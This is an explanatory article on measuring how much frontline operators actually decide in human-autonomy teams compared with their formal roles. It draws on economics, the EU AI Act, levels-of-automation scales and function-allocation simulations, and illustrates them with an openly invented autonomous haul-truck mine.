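# Measuring how much operators really decide in human-autonomy teams, compared with their formal roles

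## What is operator influence, and how can it differ from formal authority?

Operator influence is the difference that a frontline worker makes to decisions in a workplace where autonomous systems, such as driverless trucks or software that recommends actions, do part of the job. Employers and regulators usually set out the worker's formal role in writing, which may include the final say, a veto or a duty to supervise. Actual influence can be smaller than the role suggests, as when an operator is never in a position to use a veto, or larger, as when an operator with no formal say steers most of what happens. Economists, engineers and psychologists have all described this gap, but they define "authority" and "influence" differently, so any comparison of their methods has to start with what each means by these terms.

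### Teams, operators and role descriptions

A human-autonomy team is at least one person and at least one autonomous system working interdependently towards a shared goal. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, distinguish such teams from human-machine interaction, which needs only an interface and communication across it. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, lists further criteria that 76 empirical studies met, including that the autonomous agent has its own role and a significant degree of agency. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, discuss a stricter list, which also requires the machine to communicate, convey its intent and develop a shared mental model with its human partners (roughly, a common picture of the task and of who does what). They object that the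 word "autonomy" is ambiguous, since it can refer to the person, the machine or the relationship between them.

The looser definition is better for studying influence, because an operator can lose control of a decision to a system that communicates badly. A definition limited to systems that are good teammates would exclude that case.

An operator is a frontline worker who directs, supervises or works beside the autonomous system during operations. Official documents often use the word more broadly. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, applies the term "system operators" to everyone who uses the system, including contractors and maintainers. It lists preparing a business case among their tasks, which is plainly a company's job. A researcher who assumes that every duty of "the operator" belongs to the person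 at the console will overstate that person's authority.

A role description is any formal document, such as a job description, procedure or regulation, that states what an operator may or must decide. Some of these documents are more binding than others. The Western Australian code reserved "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. It advised the parties to define and agree their roles, which could differ between sites. Because the code excluded remote operations centres, the authority of someone who supervises trucks from a distant city may rest mostly on company documents.

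### An invented mine, and five terms

In this invented example, a remote controller supervises twenty autonomous haul trucks at an open-cut iron ore mine several hundred kilometres away. Dispatch software assigns each truck a load and a route, and a dispatch superintendent has authority over the routes. The trucks steer, brake and detect obstacles without human help. The controller watches a map with alerts and can send a stop command. The role description gives the controller "final authority to stop any truck".

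Real mines run on a larger scale than the invented one. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) covers a converted fleet of 78 autonomous trucks at the Roy Hill mine in Australia. The controller, the wording and every incident at the invented mine are made up. They illustrate what could happen but are not evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the invented mine |
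|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | The right to make, approve, change or stop a decision, as a role description states it | The controller may stop any truck |
| Responsibility | Being accountable for the outcome of a task, whoever or whatever carries it out | The controller answers for a collision, although the trucks do the driving |
| Practical ability to act | Having the information, skill, time and means to carry out a choice | The controller sees the hazard, and the command reaches the truck in time |
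| Decision influence | The difference an operator actually makes to which decision the team takes during operations | A truck that would have driven on stops because the controller intervened |
| Design influence | The difference an operator makes to the design of the system, its rules or the division of work | Engineers add a command that stops every truck on one road, because the controller argued for it |

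Assessing an operator's influence on a decision involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A controller who sends a stop command to a truck that is already braking exercises formal authority but does not change what the truck does.

Formal authority attaches to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate. The paper is about scientific research with AI, but the list applies equally well to a mine. "Final authority to stop any truck" does not specify who may restart or redirect the truck.

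### Formal and real authority

The best-known account of the gap is an economics paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board but often control little of what it does. The paper attributes the gap to one party knowing more than the other.

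Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. Neither knows at first what any project will pay. The principal becomes fully informed with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, each at a cost in effort. An informed principal picks the project that suits the principal best, worth *B*. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because some projects are bad enough that overruling blindly would be worse. That proposal is worth *αB* to the principal on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, expresses how far their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) for the cost of becoming informed, the principal's expected payoff is

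*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the principal is informed one time in five and the agent nine times in ten, the agent's proposal settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions, even though the principal has the right to overrule any of them.

Each unit increase in the principal's probability of being informed brings a gain of (1 − *αe*)*B*. This gain shrinks as the agent becomes better informed (higher *e*) or closer in interests (higher *α*), so the principal has less reason to make the effort. With *α* at 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the gain from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*. If the agent is a machine, improving it weakens the supervisor's reason to check it. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate's real authority grows when the superior has too many activities to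 follow or too little time before a decision is due, and both conditions hold for one controller supervising twenty trucks.

One variant of the model resembles the controller's position. The agent starts work without asking, and the principal can halt it afterwards, but at some loss. The principal therefore intervenes only when letting the work continue would cause a greater loss than stopping it. Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who deliberately stay out of minor matters to encourage initiative, which they distinguish from rubber-stamping. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart by counting interventions. A controller who rarely stops a truck may lack information, may think stopping it would do more harm than letting it continue, or may approve of what the trucks are doing.

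The model needs some care when the agent is a machine. It assumes an agent who has private interests, such as career prospects, and works harder when given more say, but truck software has no career prospects to motivate it. The model's account of information applies more easily to machines. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. Conflicting interests arise differently here, because the vendor's training limits which recommendations a commercial language model can produce, and the organisation that buys it cannot lift those limits.

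Researchers do not all use "formal authority" and "real authority" in the same way. For Aghion and Tirole (1997), formal authority comes from a contract, a law or ownership, and superior information is a source of real authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) instead associates an AI system's superior information with formal authority and the worker's contextual judgment with real authority. Two studies could therefore both cite Aghion and Tirole but identify different team members as having real authority.

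Real authority is similar to decision influence but not identical. In the model, one party or the other controls each decision, whereas an operator's influence can be partial, for instance when a warning makes a stop more likely.

### Responsibility without enough authority

The other classic account begins with blame, which Aghion and Tirole say little about. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined the kind of computer consultant that builders of expert systems then had in mind. The machine controls data gathering and offers a solution. The person supplies the data, may ask for an explanation, and then accepts or overrides the solution. The person remains responsible for the outcome and "in principle" has authority to override. Woods asked whether that authority exists in practice.

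The doubt arises because the person has so few options. Someone who can only accept or reject the machine's advice, and who will be blamed either way, may fall into what Woods called a responsibility/authority double-bind. Some users reject everything the machine offers, if necessary by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others stop deciding and never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods contrasted this with referral to a human specialist, who generally takes over both authority and responsibility. Earlier researchers had observed the same bind with simpler decision aids and in automated process control, so the argument did not depend only on the imaginary consultant.

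A person needs some expertise to filter out a machine's bad solutions, and may lose that expertise by no longer solving the problems first-hand. Their practical ability can then decline while their role description stays the same.

In the economic model, the person with formal authority sensibly defers because the other party knows more. In Woods's case, the person may have good reason to override but still hold back. Better information therefore helps in the economic model, but does little for an operator who fears the consequences of a mistaken override.

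Both problems get worse when the machine also supplies the operator's information. Douer and Meyer devised the ResQu score to calculate a person's unique contribution. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they ask how responsible a person is when everything they know about an event comes through the system. That person has the right to disagree but no independent grounds for doing so. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties an operator is accountable for, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to outcomes. They give three reasons why the two diverge. The operator may lack authority, as in Woods's bind. The operator may have authority but be unable to use it well because the system is opaque. Or the operator may be free to override anything but barely change the probability of a bad outcome,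 which depends mostly on chance and the machine's behaviour.

A faster machine can also leave the operator with less influence than their formal role implies. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes the person and the machine as each running a separate loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different rates. When the machine's loop is much faster, it acts before the person finishes deciding. An operator who is supposed to approve actions can then at best undo them, but is still accountable.

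Low operator influence is not always a design fault. Inagaki and Sheridan argued in 2012 that human capabilities are limited, so the familiar rule that the human must have final authority over automation holds only in some contexts. If a truck brakes faster than any controller could react, the controller has less influence over the decision to brake, but few people would want to restore that influence. Low measured influence does show, however, that "final authority" does not describe how the team works.

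### How the invented controller's influence departs from the wording

The controller's influence can fall short of their formal authority because of the information they receive. They see the pit only through the trucks' sensors and the alerts that the software selects. Suppose rain washes out the edge of a road, but no sensor detects it and no alert appears, so the controller lets the trucks run. On another day, an alert recommends a stop and the controller sends one. Both decisions follow the software's output, and another controller would probably have made the same ones.

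An operator with the authority to stop a vehicle can also lack influence because the command arrives too late. Suppose a pickup pulls out in front of an autonomous truck, and the truck brakes at once. The controller's stop command arrives two seconds later, after the truck has already stopped. The log contains a human stop order, even though the order made no difference.

A controller who has the facts and enough time to act can also hold back. Suppose that every stop blocks the haul road for ten minutes, that supervisors count the lost tonnes, and that the controller must justify any needless stop in writing. After a few such reports, the controller waits for near-certainty before acting. This is close to Woods's bind, because the controller is held responsible for a collision but also for a stop that nobody can prove prevented one.

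An operator can also have more influence than the role description grants. The description gives the controller no say over routes. But the controller has watched the same ramps through several wet seasons, and the superintendent, who has three pits to plan, adopts the controller's suggestions almost every time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the controller has real authority over routes without formal authority. A researcher who checked only the stop command would miss this influence. Control room staff at real mines do affect where trucks go. The trade outlet PACE Today, citing the state regulator, reported that before a serious collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, a control room operator had programmed the autonomous truck to turn right.

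Function-allocation methods and participatory design both concern how such a workplace is designed. Function-allocation methods aim to divide a team's work between people and machines and examine the consequences. As Zheng and colleagues summarise this research, it separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, and allows different levels of automation for each. At the mine, the result would be a statement of who detects, who decides and who stops, which concerns formal authority and planned work more than decision influence. Participatory design aims to give the people who will use a system a part in shaping it, so it can reveal design influence, meaning whether controllers changed the alerts, the procedures or the division of work. Consultation alone does not show that they did. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advised companies to consult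 workers on implementation and hazards, and named control room operators among those whose input good risk management needs, but a company could follow this advice without changing any alerts.

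## How can a role description be turned into something measurable?

To compare an operator's influence with their formal authority, a researcher first has to establish what that authority covers. A role description may give a controller "final authority to stop any truck", but a shift involves many kinds of decision, and several other documents may apply to each one. One solution is to code the documents, which means sorting their wording into fixed categories under written rules. The Industrial Democracy in Europe study did something similar with formal rules on workers' participation. Coding produces a baseline, a list of decisions with the rights that each person or machine holds over them. The baseline measures only formal authority, not what anyone does with those rights.

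### Collecting the documents and listing the decisions

The coder gathers every document that could grant or limit a right: the job description, operating and emergency procedures, the vendor's manual and any regulation that covers the site. For each one, the coder notes its date, who issued it, whom it binds and whether its wording is mandatory or advisory.

Dates matter because organisations reassign decision rights. Zheng and colleagues expect that as AI systems prove reliable, some decisions will pass to them with less frequent human intervention, and they recommend recording each change. Suppose a mine transfers the restart decision from controllers to software in March, and a researcher compares April's logs with January's procedures. The controllers will seem to have less influence than their formal role gives them, when the company had already withdrawn that right.

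Coders need to record software permissions separately from formal rights. If a procedure lets the controller restart a truck but the console has no restart command, the coder marks the right as granted and enters the missing command under practical ability to act. Merging the two records would hide the kind of gap the study is meant to find.

The researcher next lists the decision types. "Managing the trucks" is too coarse, because different people may hold different rights within it, while "stopping truck 14 on the north ramp" is more detailed than any document is likely to be. Zheng and colleagues advise using enough detail to distinguish the consequential judgments and assignments, and deciding the rest based on the purpose of the analysis. A researcher who splits stopping into five types but leaves routing as one will find that the controller holds most of the rights on the list. Because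 the count of rights depends on how the decisions are divided, it means little by itself, and the researcher should fix the list before coding begins.

The list should also include decisions about the rules. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule or reassigning an activity as another action that someone must have authority to take. At the invented mine, the list would therefore include setting the alert thresholds, which determine how serious a hazard must be before the software alerts the controller. Whoever sets them affects which stops the controller considers.

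### Coding who may do what

The 9A framework, which Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, is named after nine concepts that begin with A. Three of them are useful for a baseline: activity, actor and authority. For each activity, the researcher identifies who performs it, which consequential decisions it involves, and who has authority to make each one.

The paper applies this mapping to three AI systems for scientific research. In one, AutoResearchClaw, AI agents run the research and may advance from stage to stage by themselves, but a human researcher controls whether work continues past designated checkpoints. In another, Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones go on to experiments. Job titles would not have revealed these arrangements. An agent labelled "critic", for instance, may find a fault but have no right to halt the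 work. Zheng and colleagues based the mappings on published descriptions of the systems, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in real scientific settings. The framework offers sensible questions, but its reliability as a coding instrument is unknown.

The paper lists the verbs of authority without defining each one, so a coding team has to write its own definitions. In one workable set, to propose is to put an option forward, and to recommend is to advise for or against an option. To approve is to give consent that the action requires before it can go ahead. To execute is to carry the action out, to redirect is to change its course, and to stop is to block or halt it. To reassign is to give the task to another person or machine, and to escalate is to pass the decision to someone with more authority. For each decision type, the coder then checks which of these rights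 the documents give the operator. The coder does the same for everyone else involved, including the machine, because a right to approve gives the operator less control if a colleague can approve the same action independently.

Many rights come with conditions. The coder should copy out each condition and note its type, such as a triggering event, a time limit, a location or another person's consent. The coder should also record whether the wording is "may" or "must". A controller who *must* stop a truck when a person enters the haul road has the right to send the command, but no choice about whether to send it. Coders who record both wordings as "can stop" will overstate the controller's discretion.

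A condition can also concern what happens if the operator does nothing. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for supervising uncrewed naval vessels in which safety-critical actions need human approval. In the general description, the system acts only after a person approves, but in the more detailed one it can also act once a visible countdown expires. An operator who is distracted for a minute therefore prevents the action under the general description but lets it happen under the detailed one. A coder should record the countdown version as a time-limited right to stop, even if the document calls it approval.

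If no document mentions whether the controller may recommend a route, the coder should record "silent" rather than "denied", then look for a general clause that fills the gap, such as one that reserves all unlisted decisions for the superintendent. Staff members' answers about who may decide are useful, but they are evidence of custom or perceived influence and should stay out of the baseline. Otherwise, the researcher will end up comparing practice with more evidence of practice rather than with the formal role.

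Documents also conflict. A coder can settle some conflicts by ranking law above company procedure, mandatory wording above advice, and newer versions above older ones. The team should write down the ranking before anyone looks at operational data, since it would otherwise be easy to choose the reading that produces the larger gap. Where the ranking gives no answer, the coder keeps both readings and marks the conflict, because operators face the same contradictory instructions and the conflict is part of how their authority is defined.

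The baseline is more useful if it also records the operator's supporting rights and who is accountable for the outcome. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate. A coder can check whether the documents grant these rights, but not whether operators have time to use them. A later analysis will need the name of the accountable person to detect authority-responsibility mismatches.

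### The haul-truck controller's role, coded

Suppose the invented mine has a role description for the controller, a traffic procedure, an emergency procedure and a procedure for changing software settings. A coder might use these four documents to summarise the controller's position like this.

| Decision | Controller's rights | Rights of others | Conditions, silences and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
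| Stopping a truck | Approve and execute: granted | The truck may also stop itself; nobody may cancel the controller's stop | The controller must stop the truck if a person is on the road; otherwise the choice is free |
| Rerouting a truck | Approve and redirect: denied | Dispatch software proposes; the dispatch superintendent approves | Silent on whether the controller may recommend a route |
| Restarting a truck | Execute: granted with a condition | A field supervisor confirms that the road is clear | Conflict: the emergency procedure also requires the shift manager's approval after an emergency stop |
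| Changing alert thresholds | Propose: granted; approve and execute: denied | The engineering manager approves; the vendor's engineers execute | Silent on whether anyone must answer a proposal |

The controller has strong authority over stopping production but weak authority over almost everything else. The controller can stop production alone but needs another person's confirmation to resume it, which gives a cautious controller a reason to hesitate when unsure whether to stop.

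The coder read "final" to mean that no colleague may cancel the controller's stop, but it could also mean only that the controller needs no permission. For the routing row, the documents do not mention the route suggestions that the superintendent usually adopts, so the controller is not breaking a rule by making them. Entering "denied" would have classed the same conduct as overstepping.

The controller's right to propose changes to the thresholds is very weak because no one has a duty to reply. It gives the controller a formal way to influence the design, but it doesn't show whether any proposal ever changed a setting.

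### Checking that two coders agree

Coding role descriptions depends heavily on interpretation, so two people should code the same documents independently and compare results before discussing them. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of grid entries on which they match. This percentage can be misleadingly high because most people hold no right over most decisions. Both coders will therefore leave most of the grid empty, and those entries will match even if the coders disagree on the rest.

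Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ for the proportion that chance alone would produce, it is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 entries. Both find a right in 10, neither finds one in 80, and each finds a right in 5 where the other does not. They agree on 90% of the entries. Each coder finds a right in 15% of the entries, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Of the 20 entries where at least one coder finds a right, they agree on only half.

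The coders next discuss each disagreement, clarify the definitions and test the new version on documents that neither has coded. Published results should include the level of agreement from before the discussion, since talking a problem through naturally leads people to agree. Some disagreements will remain, and the study should report these ambiguities. If two careful readers cannot settle whether a clause lets the controller restart a truck, controllers on different shifts may well read it differently too.

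High agreement between coders shows that the coding rules are clear, but clear rules can still produce wrong codes. For example, two coders who both treat "must stop" as a free choice will agree perfectly, even though both have miscoded the phrase.

### Levels-of-automation scales

An older and quicker approach gives the whole arrangement a single number. Sheridan and Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave a widely used wording in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards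 at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the person.

The naval design blurred the difference between level 5, where the action cannot go ahead if the operator is absent, and level 6, where it can.

A single level of automation describes few real systems. A haul truck that brakes for an obstacle and then reports it is at level 7, while an alert that suggests a stop and leaves the controller to send the command is at level 4. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly solved this problem by giving each of the four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, its own level. The fleet could then score high on acquiring information and lower on selecting which trucks to stop. Action-specific coding is finer still, because it can separate the right to stop a truck from the right to restart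 it, even though both decisions fall under selecting an action.

Feigh and Pritchett raised a more basic objection in 2014. These scales define a level by what the machine can do, and a higher level suggests that the machine does more to determine how the whole system performs. But they pointed out that people may consistently override or second-guess a highly automated system, and that procedures and regulations may require a person to obey a less automated one, making the person an unthinking part of the mechanism.

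Suppose the mine's dispatch software reroutes trucks at level 6, but the superintendent vetoes half of its routes. The alert system only suggests stops, at level 4, but a procedure obliges the controller to act on every red alert. The alert system then has more control over what happens than the dispatch software, even though its level is lower.

The objection is convincing when a level is treated as a measure of influence, but less so when the scales are used only to describe what designers have built. It also shows how much a baseline drawn from documents can capture. A coder who separates "may" from "must" will catch the duty to obey the alerts, because it is in the documents. The superintendent's habit of vetoing routes is not written down anywhere, so only evidence from operations can reveal it.

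The scales remain useful as a shared vocabulary for design. Van Tuijn and colleagues adapted an eight-level NASA scale, giving each level a name such as "task delegation" or "goal delegation" so that designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers could discuss the options without memorising numbers. They also marked whether the person is in the loop (taking an active part in decisions), on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) or out of the loop.

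Van Tuijn and colleagues then built two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed vessels. In one, the system proposed tasks and the person chose among them. In the other, the person set goals, and the system generated tasks and started them without waiting. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with growing time pressure and had no clear overall preference. The researchers therefore combined the two, with more automation for gathering and interpreting information and more human control over sensitive actions, and two other experts evaluated the result. The experts favoured different levels of automation for different steps. Four people's judgments are weak evidence about which design works best, and the study did not test how much influence anyone had. But it concluded that authority to execute should vary with the sensitivity of the action, which fits the 9A approach of assigning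 authority action by action.

The name of a level can also mislead. The level that van Tuijn and colleagues call "mission delegation with veto" lets the person override a decision only after execution has begun. Most readers would take a veto to mean the power to prevent something, so a coder should record when the person can override and disregard the label.

### The EU AI Act as a role description

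Laws can contain role descriptions too. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for the people who oversee "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those with uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

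The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the deployer with a system that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

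Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify which decisions that authority must cover, and deployers may organise their own resources to implement the oversight measures.

When coded with the same verbs as the mine's documents, the two articles give fairly clear support for stopping a system and overriding its output, but they don't specify who may restart it or who sets its alert thresholds. A company that required a manager's signature for every override would have trouble showing that its overseers had the necessary authority, however thoroughly it trained them, while one that let them override anything would not, even if it never consulted them about settings. Article 26 does require employers to inform affected workers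 and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty doesn't give them a right to propose or approve anything.

Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification systems. A deployer may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either person can block the action. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

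Coders need to check who each duty applies to. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system when the deployer has reason to think it presents certain risks, but this duty falls on the organisation and gives the person at the screen no personal right. EU legislation on AI also uses "operator" for the companies that provide or deploy systems, and these companies can be fined a share of their worldwide turnover.

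The vagueness of "authority" has practical consequences. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but it contains none of the information needed to fill in a table like the controller's.

Neither article applied to high-risk systems as of December 2026, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities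 must comply by August 2030. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management. Until the two articles apply, a researcher can compare company documents with them, but should not code them as rights that overseers already hold.

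The position would be even more complicated for a haul-truck controller at a mine in the EU, because the amending law removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery rules that reflect the part of the Act containing Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the autonomous truck counts as machinery, its manufacturer should therefore face a comparable duty to make human oversight possible. The new rules do not have to reflect Article 26, so its explicit requirement to give overseers authority might never cover the controller.

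## What do function-allocation methods reveal about who decides?

Early guidance on function allocation, or how to divide a team's work, compared people and machines by ability. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed people as better at improvising, inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines as better at repetitive tasks and handling many operations at once. Later methods, which designers can use before a system exists, also examine the extra work that an allocation creates, such as monitoring a machine or passing it information.

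Coding a mine's documents shows which decisions a controller is allowed to make. A function-allocation analysis shows what work the controller would have to do to make them, and who else could do it. The analysis therefore measures planned work and practical ability to act. It does not measure decision influence, but it can set an upper limit on an operator's influence.

### Plans, calculations and two vocabularies

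Many of these methods describe roles without measuring anything. *Function Allocation* (June 2025) presented the first findings of a literature review by three researchers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one from Idaho National Laboratory. They were looking for techniques that suit current technology and give designers more than a description of who does what. A longer review that December, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), narrowed 8,729 publications to 123. About 39% of these took a qualitative approach, 24% a quantitative one and 27% a mixture. The quantitative approaches were not significantly newer than the others. Most of the publications (112) discussed levels of automation.

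The qualitative methods generally rely on expert discussion, operating experience or a division of tasks by the kind of thinking involved. They do not require measuring how people and machines perform in operation. If a table from such a study lists the operator as approving restarts, that entry describes the operator's planned role.

Some quantitative methods reallocate work during a shift. Dickerson and colleagues describe one in which an algorithm divides an assembly job between a worker and a robot according to how demanding each task is. It then tracks the worker's speed and errors, gives the robot more tasks if the worker falls behind, and returns them once the worker recovers. The worker doesn't decide any of these changes. A researcher should therefore ask who may change an allocation as well as what it contains.

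Researchers also use conflicting names for what they allocate. According to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), US nuclear guidance defines function allocation as assigning "responsibility" for carrying out functions to personnel, automation or both. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) calls much the same assignment "authority", which it defines as "the requirement for an agent to execute a task". It uses "responsibility" only to mean accountability for the outcome.

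Neither term means formal authority. An autopilot that must hold a heading has authority in Ijtsma and colleagues' sense, but no right to choose the heading. The controller at the invented mine may stop any truck, but has no authority in their sense over the driving, because the trucks execute it. Someone who took "authority" in the aviation study to mean "the final say" would misunderstand its main result.

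### Simulating a team's work

Work Models that Compute, or WMC, is a simulation platform for testing how an allocation would work out over time. Johnson describes it in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of a 2006–2010 Georgia Tech project for NASA. Its smallest parts are resources and actions. A resource is an aspect of the environment that has a value, such as an airspeed of 195 knots. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one moment. It "gets" the values of some resources and "sets" the values of others. For example, a pilot who controls airspeed by hand gets the current airspeed and sets a new one.

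If the autopilot takes over this action, the pilot gains a new one, entering a target speed, and the model gains a resource, the target speed itself. Both exist only because two agents now share the job, so Johnson classes them as teamwork rather than the taskwork of flying.

Each action has two labels relevant to influence: the executing agent, who carries it out, and the responsible agent, who is accountable for its outcome. Because these labels are separate from the description of the work, an analyst can reassign a task to another agent and rerun the same flight. The analyst also records each action's duration, priority and next due time.

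The simulation then runs as a loop. The software sorts all the actions by due time and passes the earliest to its executing agent, which carries it out and may change some resources in doing so. The software then calculates when that action is next due, returns it to the list and moves on to whichever action is now earliest. Some actions recur at fixed intervals, while the timing of others depends on the situation. For a pilot monitoring progress towards a waypoint, the interval to the next check is the remaining distance divided by the aircraft's maximum airspeed. If that maximum is 400 knots, the pilot would check again after three minutes when 20 nautical miles away, but after 45 seconds when 5 nautical miles away.

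"Decision actions" apply rules to the current situation to select a strategy, such as following a programmed route or steering by selected headings. The modeller writes those rules, so a simulated pilot's decision is the modeller's decision about what pilots do.

The basic simulated agent does everything at once and without mistakes. A more elaborate version can handle only a limited number of actions at a time, and it delays or interrupts the least important ones when it reaches the limit.

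At the invented mine, a modeller might define an action called "brake for an obstacle", which would get the distance to the obstacle and set the truck's speed. The truck would be the executing agent and the controller the responsible agent. This captures the division of work quite well, but no field records who had the right to decide that the truck should brake. A researcher would have to take that from the coded role description.

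### Eight issues, and the three that bear on influence

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, developed metrics for eight issues that an allocation can raise:

- workload
- the stability of the work environment
- mismatches between responsibility and authority
- incoherent allocations
- automation that interrupts people
- automation working outside its boundary conditions, meaning the conditions it can handle
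- limits on people's ability to adapt to the situation
- mission performance

Mismatches, incoherence and limits on adaptation bear most on influence. The NASA report tested all eight on a simulated Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles, with four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation. The most automated one did not yet exist and assumed that air traffic controllers could send instructions straight to the aircraft's computer.

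| Allocation | The pilot's part in guiding the aircraft | Functions with a mismatch | Functions that one agent holds entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Monitors while the automation receives and follows instructions | 3 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Mostly automated | Receives instructions and programs the automation | 2 | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Mixed | Sets altitude and speed targets while the automation follows the route | 1 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
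| Mostly manual | Sets heading, altitude and speed targets | 0 | 16 of 21 (76%) |

A **mismatch** occurs when one agent executes a function and another is responsible for it. The metric counts these functions, along with the monitoring they create for the responsible agent. In the highly automated version, the automation managed waypoints, the vertical profile and communication with air traffic control, but the pilot was responsible for all three.

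The zero in the last row depends on Johnson's assumption that certification made the automation responsible for its basic tasks as well as authorised to do them. Even in the mostly manual version, the autopilot and autothrottle still moved the controls to hold the pilot's targets. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026), however, argues that responsibility cannot rest with an AI system. If the same principle applies to an autopilot, each allocation gains three mismatches (heading, airspeed and vertical speed). The counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the order stays the same but no version is free of mismatches.

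The two more automated versions also created more mismatch monitoring during the simulated flights. Simulated pilots dropped this monitoring altogether when they were in "opportunistic" mode, responding only to immediate needs, or when they had reached their workload limit. The modellers had written both behaviours into the simulation by leaving this monitoring out of the opportunistic mode and giving most monitoring a low priority, so the results are not evidence that busy pilots stop supervising. The simulation does indicate when a pilot who behaved like this would stop checking functions for which the pilot was still responsible.

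An **incoherent allocation** splits closely related work between agents. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while the automation controls the throttle, each affects the speed and can disturb the other's work. One metric of coherence is the percentage of functions that a single agent holds entirely. The highly automated version scored only 67%, partly because the automation received air traffic instructions while the pilot still had to change radio frequencies. During a simulation, an analyst can also count resource conflicts, in which two agents try to set the same value.

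A system would score 100% whether it gave every function to the automation or to the pilot, so a high percentage does not mean that the person has much influence. The percentage also depends on how the modeller divides the work into functions, as Johnson acknowledged, so it is useful only for comparing allocations within one model. Resource conflicts are more relevant to influence because they show which decisions an operator and a machine could both affect.

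**Limits on adaptation** arise when an allocation is designed for one pattern of behaviour but the situation calls for another. Johnson assessed this mainly by judgment. The keypad for programming the flight computer suits a pilot planning ahead, and the panel for setting immediate targets suits one working through procedures. No cockpit interface explicitly supported a pilot who could only react.

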